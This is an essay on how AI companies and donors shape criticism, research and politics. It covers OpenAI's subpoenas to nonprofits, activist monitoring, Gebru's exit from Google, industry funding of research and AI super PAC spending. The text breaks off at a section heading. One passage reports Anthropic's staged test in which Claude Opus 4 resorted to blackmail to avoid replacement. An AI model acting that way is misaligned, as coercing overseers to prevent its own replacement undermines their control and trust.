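Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected on the day Calvin's posts appeared. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, quotes him as saying, at "possibly a risk to my whole career", that "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but thought OpenAI could fight him with what was already public. He wrote that the company could not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

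Achiam compared the episode with the exit contracts. He thought OpenAI should have learned from them that it could lose people's trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy". He also praised OpenAI's staff at length and said he would not work there if the company were not sincerely committed to good.

Achiam's post could have cost him his job, so he very probably meant it. But he wrote about how the company had behaved and did not claim to know why it had sent the subpoenas. Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody at OpenAI knew about them. The post is therefore weak evidence of what the people who approved the demands wanted, though it is good evidence that a loyal senior employee found them hard to defend.

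Achiam's fear for his career doesn't prove that OpenAI punishes dissent, either. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise scathing about the company's conduct, thinks an employer can reasonably expect staff not to air its problems in public. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Achiam's team and made him its chief futurist, but no public evidence connects that change to his post.

### What the court decided

Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI for its conduct in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side demands evidence. The judge had earlier let OpenAI investigate Musk's bid, but in August 2025 expressed second thoughts after seeing how much the company was "attempting to drive through this opening". Koenig reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (2025) that the judge blocked further discovery on the bid and on any involvement by Meta for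 the time being.

This supports the complaint that OpenAI was asking for too much. But the judge was dealing with discovery in the Musk case as a whole, and no court seems to have ruled on the subpoenas to the nonprofits or on OpenAI's motives for sending them. Musk's lawsuit also did not settle whether the restructuring was lawful. According to DW, the judge dismissed his claims in May 2026 after accepting an advisory jury's finding that he had sued too late.

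### The cost to the groups, and whether they went quiet

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. When Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, every insurer he approached refused, and at least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable, and that's another way of constraining speech," he told Field. An uninsured group has to think harder before publishing an accusation that might get it sued. OpenAI could have caused this chilling effect without intending to, since it may never have thought about insurance.

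The best-known recipients kept criticising. Calvin said nothing about the wider demands for about two months, but he told Goldman he was waiting for the governor to sign SB 53, because he wanted people to discuss the bill rather than a fight between Encode and OpenAI. The Midas Project went on to investigate industry-funded political groups. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations was still urging California's attorney general to revisit the deal that let OpenAI complete its restructuring, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

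If OpenAI meant to keep these groups quiet, it mostly failed and instead brought their complaints far more publicity. But not all of that publicity helped them. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told Field that people "end up with a story about the subpoenas" instead of one about the restructuring, which went ahead in October 2025.

Nobody has counted the people who were intimidated into silence, but they are most likely to be little known. A former employee who reads that OpenAI has demanded a watchdog's confidential conversations may decide not to talk to that watchdog. A charity with one member of staff may choose to work on a different subject. Johnston said the subpoenas had not worked on him but might have if he had been less experienced or more easily intimidated.

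### The report that Anthropic monitors activists

In September 2026 *The American Prospect*, a left-leaning US magazine, reported that Anthropic monitors activists. The report drew on job postings and interviews, which can support some conclusions better than others.

Job postings are good evidence of a company's plans because the company describes the work itself, but they can't show whom the new employee eventually watched, or how. Their value as evidence depends mostly on the wording. In September 2020 Amazon advertised for intelligence analysts who would track, among other things, "labor organizing threats" to the company. Organising a union is legal, so the phrase suggested that Amazon regarded lawful opposition as a danger. Amazon withdrew the advertisements and said the description was a mistake. A posting for someone to assess only threats to staff and buildings would support a much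 weaker conclusion, because almost any large company might publish it.

Interviews can fill in what a posting leaves out, depending on who is speaking. Someone who did the monitoring can describe its purpose, but an activist who noticed a guard taking photographs can't know where the pictures went.

AI companies do have a security problem. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after an apparent threat from a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI, and in April 2026 someone attacked Altman's home with a petrol bomb. A security team needs to follow public announcements of protests, and it will inevitably learn about peaceful people as it does so, because it can't tell in advance which protesters are dangerous.

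The same analyst could serve two purposes. She might read a protest group's public posts to work out how many guards a building needs on Saturday, but she might also compile a file on who funds the group and what it plans to tell legislators. The second task does little for anyone's safety. The best evidence of Anthropic's purpose would be who receives the analysts' reports and what the reports contain. If they go to the policy or communications staff, or cover peaceful critics who have never come near an office, security alone would not explain them. The postings and interviews make *The American Prospect*'s charge plausible, but they fall well short of showing that Anthropic has tried to silence anyone.

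Monitoring can discourage people who know about it, even if it is harmless. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American government surveillance in June 2013, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found a sharp fall in visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles, which people have every right to read. A company has far less power over its critics than a government does, so the effect is probably smaller. Still, a lab employee thinking of attending an activists' meeting might stay at home after reading that the lab was watching.

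### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, according to prosecutors, was carrying a document that warned of human extinction by AI and named executives of AI companies. Two days later, police arrested two people on suspicion of firing a gun near the house. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

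Altman responded on his blog within a day of the first attack. He mentioned an "incendiary" article about him, which readers took to be a long investigation in *The New Yorker*, and wrote that he had underestimated the power of words and narratives. He also accepted that much criticism of the industry came from sincere concern, and asked everyone to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. He later said he regretted the word "incendiary". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said some of the talk about AI was irresponsible and had consequences. Some supporters of the industry went further on social media and blamed the whole movement that warns of extinction.

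PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to developing the most powerful AI systems, condemned the attack. It said the suspect had joined its public chat server and posted a few dozen messages over about two years, but had held no role in the group and had not explicitly called for violence there. Stop AI, which has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in peaceful protests, said he had asked on Stop AI's server whether talking about violence would get him banned, and someone told him it would.

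These replies answer the accusation that the groups encouraged him. They don't fully answer Lehane, because an argument can influence someone its author has never met and would have tried to stop. If the prosecutors are right about the document, the suspect took warnings of extinction seriously and drew a terrible conclusion from them. Some prominent people have also used violent images. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban on training powerful AI. A careless reader might remember only the bombing, although Yudkowsky was describing how states might enforce a treaty and opposes attacks by individuals.

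So it is fair to ask people who warn of extinction to write with such readers in mind. Without changing their estimate of the danger, they can avoid calling researchers murderers, keep home addresses out of their posts, and say plainly that violence is wrong and useless.

The complaint is unfair when it is about the estimate itself, because heads of labs have given similar warnings. Altman did so in his 2015 blog post, and in 2023 Dario Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at between 10% and 25%. If such warnings are too dangerous for a PauseAI volunteer to repeat, they are also too dangerous for the head of a lab, who reaches far more people. If ten million people took the warnings seriously and one of them threw a bomb, everyone who issues such warnings would have a reason to choose their words with care, but the attack would hardly be evidence that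 the warnings are false or that the rest of those people are dangerous.

Altman's mention of the article was also a problem because *The New Yorker*'s investigation was largely about whether people could trust him, while the suspect's document was about extinction. The article came out a few days before the attack, but that is only slight evidence of a connection. Reporters have to be able to question the honesty of powerful people without taking the blame whenever a stranger attacks one of them.

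Even so, the statements are poor evidence of a plan to discredit peaceful critics. Altman wrote in anger, hours after someone had attacked his home, and almost anyone in his position might have looked for someone to blame. He also withdrew the word that caused the most offence. Lehane asked industry leaders to tone down their own rhetoric too, so he did not put all the responsibility on critics.

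Blaming critics, even unfairly, is a way of answering them. It would become silencing if a company used the attack to get peaceful groups banned from platforms, cut off from donors or investigated. There is no public sign that OpenAI tried to do this.

The statements may still have had an effect. PauseAI had to explain its connection with a man it barely knew when many people were hearing of the group for the first time. Someone considering joining might have found the association too embarrassing, or might have been reassured that the group rejects violence.

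### Intent and effect

The evidence of intent is strongest for the subpoenas, because OpenAI's requests went well beyond its stated purpose and an executive defended them. The requests show that the company was willing to burden small critics, but not whether it wanted to frighten them. The subpoenas' effects are also the best documented. Recipients faced legal work and stress, and one group could not buy insurance, but none is known to have given up. A plan by Anthropic to watch activists would not by itself show that the company wanted to deter them, and nobody has shown that the monitoring changed what anyone said. The remarks after the attacks on Altman's home look more like anger and worry than strategy, and any harm they did was to the reputation of peaceful campaigners rather than to their freedom to speak.

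## Company influence on published research about AI risk

A company that decides what researchers may publish has less need to intimidate critics. Labs review their own scientists' papers before release, and many outside researchers depend on companies for money, computing power and data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies can use these advantages to shape what the public learns without anyone faking a result. For example, a company can fund scientists whose methods and opinions already suit it, without interfering in their work. Those scientists will then publish more papers and train more students, so their methods and opinions will become more common across the field.

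### Timnit Gebru's paper at Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, and six co-authors submitted a conference paper on the present harms of large language models. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes a draft in which they warned that training the models used a lot of energy, that the training data contained racist and sexist language and was too large to check, and that fluent machine-written text could fool people. Google's search engine already used such a model.

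Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces both sides' emails. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, submitted the paper without waiting for comments, and ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. A senior manager then gave her about a week to retract it. When she asked what was wrong with it, she learned that her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she could not know who had written them.

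Dean and Gebru also disagree about how she left. Dean said that Gebru had told Google she would leave unless it met several conditions, such as naming everyone it had consulted, and that Google accepted her resignation. Gebru wrote "I hadn't resigned" in a post quoted by Information Age, and said she had planned to discuss the conditions after her holiday. A Google manager told her that her employment should end sooner than she had proposed because of an email she had sent to colleagues (Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*). Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, but Google chose the date and gave her conduct as the reason, which is closer to a dismissal than an ordinary resignation.

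Dean's criticisms don't fully explain why Google wanted the paper withdrawn. Authors can easily add missing references, and Emily Bender, a co-author at the University of Washington, said she was open to suggestions. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". NDTV reported that Dean later acknowledged the paper made valid points but said its gaps had made Google uncomfortable about "putting Google affiliation on it".

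Google had begun to control research more tightly that year. According to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), authors had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on certain "sensitive topics", including bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) quotes a manager who told authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone" but added that this did not mean hiding from real challenges. Reuters relied on internal messages as well as interviews, so this is good evidence that Google sometimes edited research for its tone. Gebru's managers therefore probably disliked the paper's message, although they may also have sincerely thought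 it one-sided.

The paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the most famous in its field, partly because of the dispute. In a note, the authors said seven people had written it but their employer had required some of them to remove their names. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-leader and co-author, saying she had broken its security rules. That month its research executives told staff they would change the review process before July, according to BusinessLive's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Bender feared a chilling effect on other AI ethics researchers, many of whom worked for large companies. Any such effect would mostly take the form of papers that researchers chose not to write.

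### Publication limits at DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's later restrictions had a more ordinary commercial purpose. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the lab had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Its reporters had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

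The scientists said that DeepMind had held back work showing its own models performing poorly, and also work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). The first could be explained by a wish to protect its reputation, but a company that cared only about looking better than its rivals would have published the work on OpenAI's models. Perhaps DeepMind wanted to avoid a public quarrel.

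Limits on publication can also change who works at a lab. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that in mid-2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The company that compiled these figures thinks the publication rules may have contributed. Staff also blamed low morale and better-paid offers elsewhere, so it is hard to say how much the rules mattered.

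Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a WIRED report. In an internal farewell message, he wrote that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Anonymous sources told WIRED that the company had become more cautious about publishing work on job losses and preferred positive findings, such as an estimate that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

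OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic work and that its analysis covered possible disruptions as well as benefits. Jason Kwon told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that because it builds the technology, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". He may have meant that OpenAI should help solve the problems it describes, or that researchers should consider how their findings will affect the company.

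Cunningham was writing to colleagues who knew the team's work and could have contradicted him, so his complaint deserves some weight. But neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* identifies a finding that OpenAI withheld. Gizmodo reports that the chief economist, who ran the team, answered to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. Lehane, whose job is to win political support for the company, was therefore also responsible for its research on job losses. That is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that he interfered.

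Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had made a milder complaint when he left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that so many people reviewed the company's publications that it was hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He gave freedom to publish as one of several reasons for leaving, and still called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work.

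A company can also pressure authors it doesn't employ. In 2023 Altman rebuked Helen Toner, an OpenAI board member who worked at Georgetown University, over a paper she had already published, which implicitly criticised the company (Fortune, 2024).

### Hiring, grants and computing credits

When a lab hires a researcher, it gains the right to review her papers. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) checked the authors' affiliations on 58,687 papers about language processing. Overall, 27.65% had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. Only 2.68% of all the papers had company authors but no academic co-authors.

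These figures show how many papers companies were involved in, but not whether that involvement changed any conclusions. A company's name under the title warns readers about a possible conflict of interest, but they may not learn of ties such as grants and consulting, because the association that runs the field's main conferences does not require authors to declare them. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, which would be a much better test of influence.

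The largest study of grants is *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025), which is based on a search for funders' names in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers that acknowledged company money rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, the median number of citations was 86 for those that acknowledged company funding, 44 for those that acknowledged only public or nonprofit funding, and 10 for those that acknowledged none.

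Researchers may cite a paper because it is good or because it introduces a tool they use. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, a programming library that Meta created and much of the field relies on. Companies also have more computing power and can choose to fund people already well known. So the medians show that many people build on company-funded work, but they are not evidence that companies distort it.

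Two of the study's other results are weaker than they look. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. They seem to have divided each group's h5-index by its number of papers. A group has an h5-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. The company-funded group scored 570 and the other group, five times as large, scored 893, so a paper needed 570 citations to count in the first group and 893 in the second. They also say that the type of funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but 0.133 is the correlation. The share of variation is the square of that, about 1.8%.

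Their title also refers to the "greater insularity" of company-funded papers. These papers cited one another about two percentage points more than average, but the corresponding figure was even higher for the other two groups.

Companies also support research with computing credits, which let outsiders use their models or machines for free. Acknowledgements don't always mention credits, so Gnewuch and Ruas probably missed some of this support. A university group that needs new credits every year may plausibly hesitate to annoy the company that provides them, but the effect of credits on researchers' conclusions seems to have been studied less than the effects of the other routes of influence.

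### Who gets the data

Much of the evidence on data access comes from social media, where only the companies can see what users do. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that researchers who joined a data-sharing programme with Meta, which owns Facebook, waited almost two years for the data. After writing several papers, the researchers found that the data omitted nearly half the users whose political leanings were known. There is no sign that Meta omitted them deliberately.

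Bak-Coleman and colleagues also compare the standards that researchers used for good and bad news about Meta. In a study of the 2020 US election, votes for Donald Trump were 2.6% lower among people who had stopped using the platform. A difference that large would arise by chance 1.5% of the time. After the researchers corrected for the number of effects they had tested, the figure was 7.6%, above the usual 5% threshold. In an earlier study of benefits to users' well-being, Meta's own researchers had accepted anything below 10%. The election result would have met that standard even after the correction. The correction was good practice, but the looser standard for good news was a problem.

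Outsiders can study AI models more easily than social networks, because anyone can type in a question and record the answer. But they can't see how millions of other people use the same model, or what the company found when it investigated complaints. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour can also break the company's terms of use. In March 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect people who do this in good faith from lawsuits and account suspensions.

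### Undisclosed ties

The best study of hidden industry ties is also about social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The researchers used public records to look for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their employees. They counted only ties within the period covered by the journal's rules, which was three to five years.

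Nearly half of the articles (49%, 95% credible interval 43% to 55%) had an industry tie, but readers could have learned of one from only 20% of all the articles. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Among the 80 academic editors, 34% also had a tie, as did about 30% of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named.

The true figures may be higher, because public records showed only 14% of the years of company funding that the team found on editors' CVs. But the team also defined ties broadly. The most common tie was an earlier collaboration, so an academic who had once written a paper with a Microsoft engineer would count even if she had never received company money. Bak-Coleman and West's team acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the ties changed anyone's research. They also list their own ties, including one through a university centre that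 has accepted money and computing credits from Microsoft.

Undisclosed industry ties matter most when authors are giving advice. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article that called for strong evidence of risk before governments commit to far-reaching rules. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed industry ties. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai.

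The omission was a fault, because AI rules could cost those companies money and a legislator who knew about the ties might have read the article differently. In October 2024 the authors disclosed in a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but still did not name the companies. Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which implies a motive they don't demonstrate. The founders' roles were public, and Casper and colleagues report no such ties for the other 12 authors, who supported the same position. The article also called for incident reporting and a registry, which could burden AI companies.

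### What labs choose to study

A company's published research can all be sound and still leave out subjects that would embarrass the company. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looks for such gaps in 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. A language model classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability.

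Strauss and colleagues found that company research concentrated on testing models and making them follow instructions before release, while work on bias had come to be done mostly by academics. They then searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks to users of AI products, and found matches in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. They cite the company figure to accuse companies of severely neglecting these risks, but the university figure is also low, and the breakdown by topic makes the difference look less suspicious.

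| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| All other topics | 14 (0.9%) | 34 (1.0%) |

*Percentages are shares of each group's generative AI papers, calculated from the counts that Strauss and colleagues report. Some papers appear under more than one topic.*

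Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap. Without them, the topics add up to about 3.5% of company papers and 3.2% of university papers. Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers as universities did to accuracy, a weakness of the companies' own products. Universities often have medical schools and political scientists, which might explain why they published more on medicine and misinformation, even if companies had no wish to hide harm. Strauss and colleagues also mention in a footnote that safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers.

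A company may have good reasons for shifting its research topics, and the shift does not make its results false. A lab that thinks future models could escape human control will study control, and it can do some of that work better than a university. The choice of topics still affects the public debate, because legislators have less evidence about subjects that few people study. Bak-Coleman and West's team found a similar pattern in social media research. Industry ties were unusually common in papers on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in papers on how the platforms themselves work.

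### When labs publish damaging findings

Labs also publish research that makes their own products look bad. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs of a staged test in which a fictional company planned to replace it. Strauss and colleagues cite Anthropic's research on models that flatter users and a 2025 report by the company describing criminals' use of Claude for recruitment fraud and malware. They left out system cards, the documents in which labs describe a new model's tests and failures, so they missed one of the main places where companies publish bad news.

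Publishing these findings is strong evidence against the idea that labs hide everything unflattering. The blackmail test is weaker evidence that they publish whatever they find, because it was artificial and people who think fear sells AI can call it advertising. The report on fraud and malware is harder to dismiss, since it described crimes people had committed with a product Anthropic was selling at the time. But a company might publish some damaging findings and withhold others, and outsiders would see only the published ones.

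Finding out how many studies AI companies leave unpublished would require a record of the studies they start, like the registers of drug trials. In their 2025 article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals require independent ethical approval, and perhaps registration, for companies' experiments on people, so that outsiders could see how many are never published. This requirement would cover a study of how ChatGPT affects its users, but not a laboratory test of a model.

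Gebru's and Cunningham's complaints are about bias and the economy, while many of the labs' frankest publications are about models that deceive people or resist control. This fits the theory that labs prefer to discuss dangers that are less of a threat to their current business. It may also be because many safety researchers joined the labs to study loss of control.

### Research paid for by donors who fear AI

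Charities that worry about AI can influence research in many of the same ways as companies. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety and asked for proposals in 21 areas. Researchers who think the danger is imaginary are unlikely to apply, so such grants can fill the literature with work by people who share the charity's concerns.

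Strauss and colleagues think this has already happened. They blame both commerce and "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with human extinction, for the narrow focus of company research. They say the ideology spread to universities through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which received more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy when it opened in 2016. But their data on which subjects researchers chose don't show how far donors influenced those choices and how far the researchers themselves judged the subjects important.

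The study also had a funder with views on the industry. The Omidyar Network, which campaigns for more control over technology companies, helped pay for it. That is a reason to check the study's claim about neglect, which readers can do using the breakdown by topic, but it is a poor reason to ignore the counts.

No study appears to have compared the conclusions of donor-funded research on AI risk with those of independent research, so it is unclear whether donor funding affects what researchers conclude. Donors have no product to sell, but Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both own part of Anthropic, and researchers who take their money should disclose it, just as they should disclose money from Google. Open Philanthropy set a good example in 2017 when it gave OpenAI $30 million and disclosed that Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, was also an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and that its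 executive director was engaged to his sister.

University research is not automatically better than research paid for by a company or a donor. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on interviews with experts, reports both doubts about the neutrality of company research and respect for companies' data and staff. It also reports that many companies and nonprofits have no formal ethics review for research on people. One interviewee thought AI safety researchers were probably somewhat prejudiced against traditional academia because they believed much of the good work had come from elsewhere. If so, safety researchers might overlook an academic's criticism even if no company or donor asked them to.

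## Political money, paid influencers and anonymous accounts

Companies and donors with a stake in AI fund research and election advertising, and some also pay people to post online. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterm elections. The money came from two networks that want opposite laws. OpenAI's president is among the biggest donors to one, and Anthropic is the biggest known donor to the other.

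Some larger totals measure other things. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts $250 million, but about $170 million of that came from cryptocurrency groups. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups, which didn't spend all of it on elections. Much of that money paid for a fight within the industry, although the center, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, treats the donors as one industry buying the policies it wants.

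### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, a political network launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) reports that, according to federal filings, the network has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders. In April, the network claimed a total of more than $140 million, including affiliated groups (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Koltai found that it had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, a super PAC aimed at Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which is aimed at Republicans.

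Critics often call Leading the Future OpenAI's super PAC, but Brockman gave his own money, and Koltai does not list the company as a donor. When reporters asked OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, about it, he replied, "That's not OpenAI." The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, rejects this answer in *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* and calls the super PAC Lehane's own creation. If the project is right about Lehane's role, OpenAI helped to design the super PAC without paying for it.

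The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a dark-money group, meaning it need not disclose its donors. Anthropic has announced that it gave the group $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also gave the network $1 million of his own money. Gizmodo reports that Brad Carson, who co-leads the network, had approached wealthy donors at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

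Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections. Filings that Koltai examined show that Public First Action gave $24.3 million to three super PACs. If Anthropic's condition covers the full $40 million, the super PACs' money must have come from donors whom the public cannot identify. Even so, Anthropic's gift could indirectly help fund campaigns, because if it pays for staff and lobbying, the group can spend its other donations on campaigns.

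### Other spenders

Several smaller or less open groups also took part. Innovation Council Action announced a planned $100 million campaign for candidates who support President Trump, but that figure doesn't show what the group spent. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found no information about its donors.

Meta focused on the states, which have passed most American AI laws. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million to help state politicians friendly to the AI industry. The $79 million total excludes state races, so it understates what AI companies spent on politics that year.

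On the other side, a super PAC called Guardrails Alliance had raised about $5 million and hoped to raise at least $15 million more, according to Blavity. Conservative groups and child safety campaigners launched the Alliance for a Better Future in March to push for tougher rules. The new group was ready to spend on polling and public relations, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026).

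| Group | Known donors | Sum | Aim | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | $125 million received | National rules that override state laws | Many of the firms its super PACs pay |
| Build American AI | Leading the Future | $500,000 received by the end of 2025 | The same | Any other donors |
| Innovation Council Action | None | $100 million planned | Elect Trump's supporters | All donors |
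| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million planned | Elect state politicians friendly to AI | |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $40 million from Anthropic | Stronger safeguards | Any other donors |

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks spent more on a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026 than on any other contest. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's total for both networks is slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost, although the supporters of regulation outspent their opponents by almost two to one.

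Advertising against a politician does not silence him, because he can reply and voters decide whom to believe. Such advertising comes closer to silencing if the aim is to frighten other legislators. *The Influence Machine* cites an analysis on the forum LessWrong, according to which Leading the Future chose Bores long before the vote to "make an example" of him. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) also describes the spending as a way to punish lawmakers who push state rules. According to Sledge, the cryptocurrency industry set the pattern in 2024, when its super PAC punished opponents and gave money to allies in both parties.

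These descriptions of the network's motives come from outsiders, but the amount spent supports them. One seat among 435 rarely decides whether a bill passes, so spending $8 million to keep one man out of the House makes more sense if the donors expected other politicians to notice.

The attack ads had little to do with AI policy. They accused Bores of "enabling ICE", the federal immigration police, because he had worked at the software company Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, donated to the network that paid for the ads.

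### What the ads were about

Bores's race was typical in this respect. Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns from the two networks and found that the ads often did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) had reported in April that most ads from AI super PACs did not explicitly mention it. One ad from American Mission came fairly close to doing so, promising that a Texas candidate would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable.

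Both networks funded ads with different political messages for different voters. Leading the Future funded an ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs ran ads that were friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience.

An innocent explanation for leaving AI out of the ads is that campaign advertisers normally talk about whatever matters most to voters, and few voters choose a member of Congress because of AI. But polls showed that most people were sceptical of AI, so Leading the Future also had its own reason to avoid the subject. Public First had less reason to avoid it, because its views on AI were popular, but it often did so too.

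An ad that never mentions AI can affect who wins a seat and whom the winner feels grateful to, but not what viewers think about AI risk. Much of the general election money went to candidates who were almost certain to win anyway. White says of the cryptocurrency groups that this strategy rewards loyal politicians and improves the donors' record of backing winners. The AI networks, too, are more likely to be seeking goodwill in the next Congress than trying to persuade the public.

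### Gaps in the filings

A super PAC must report whom it pays as well as who gives it money. American Mission and Think Big reported that more than 90% of their spending went to two Delaware companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both companies were registered on the same day in 2025 and give mail centres as their official addresses. By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through such companies (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

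The Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission in May, and argues in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* that neither company looks like a genuine business that deals with its super PAC at arm's length. No ruling on the complaint appears to be public, and Leading the Future did not answer Sledge's request for comment. A campaign may have ordinary commercial reasons to hide its suppliers from competitors, but this prevents anyone from using the filings to check whether Leading the Future's super PACs paid a particular publicist or influencer.

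Public First's main disclosure gap is the source of its income. Its super PACs name Public First Action as their donor, but Public First Action does not have to name most of its own donors.

### Supporters and influencers for Build American AI

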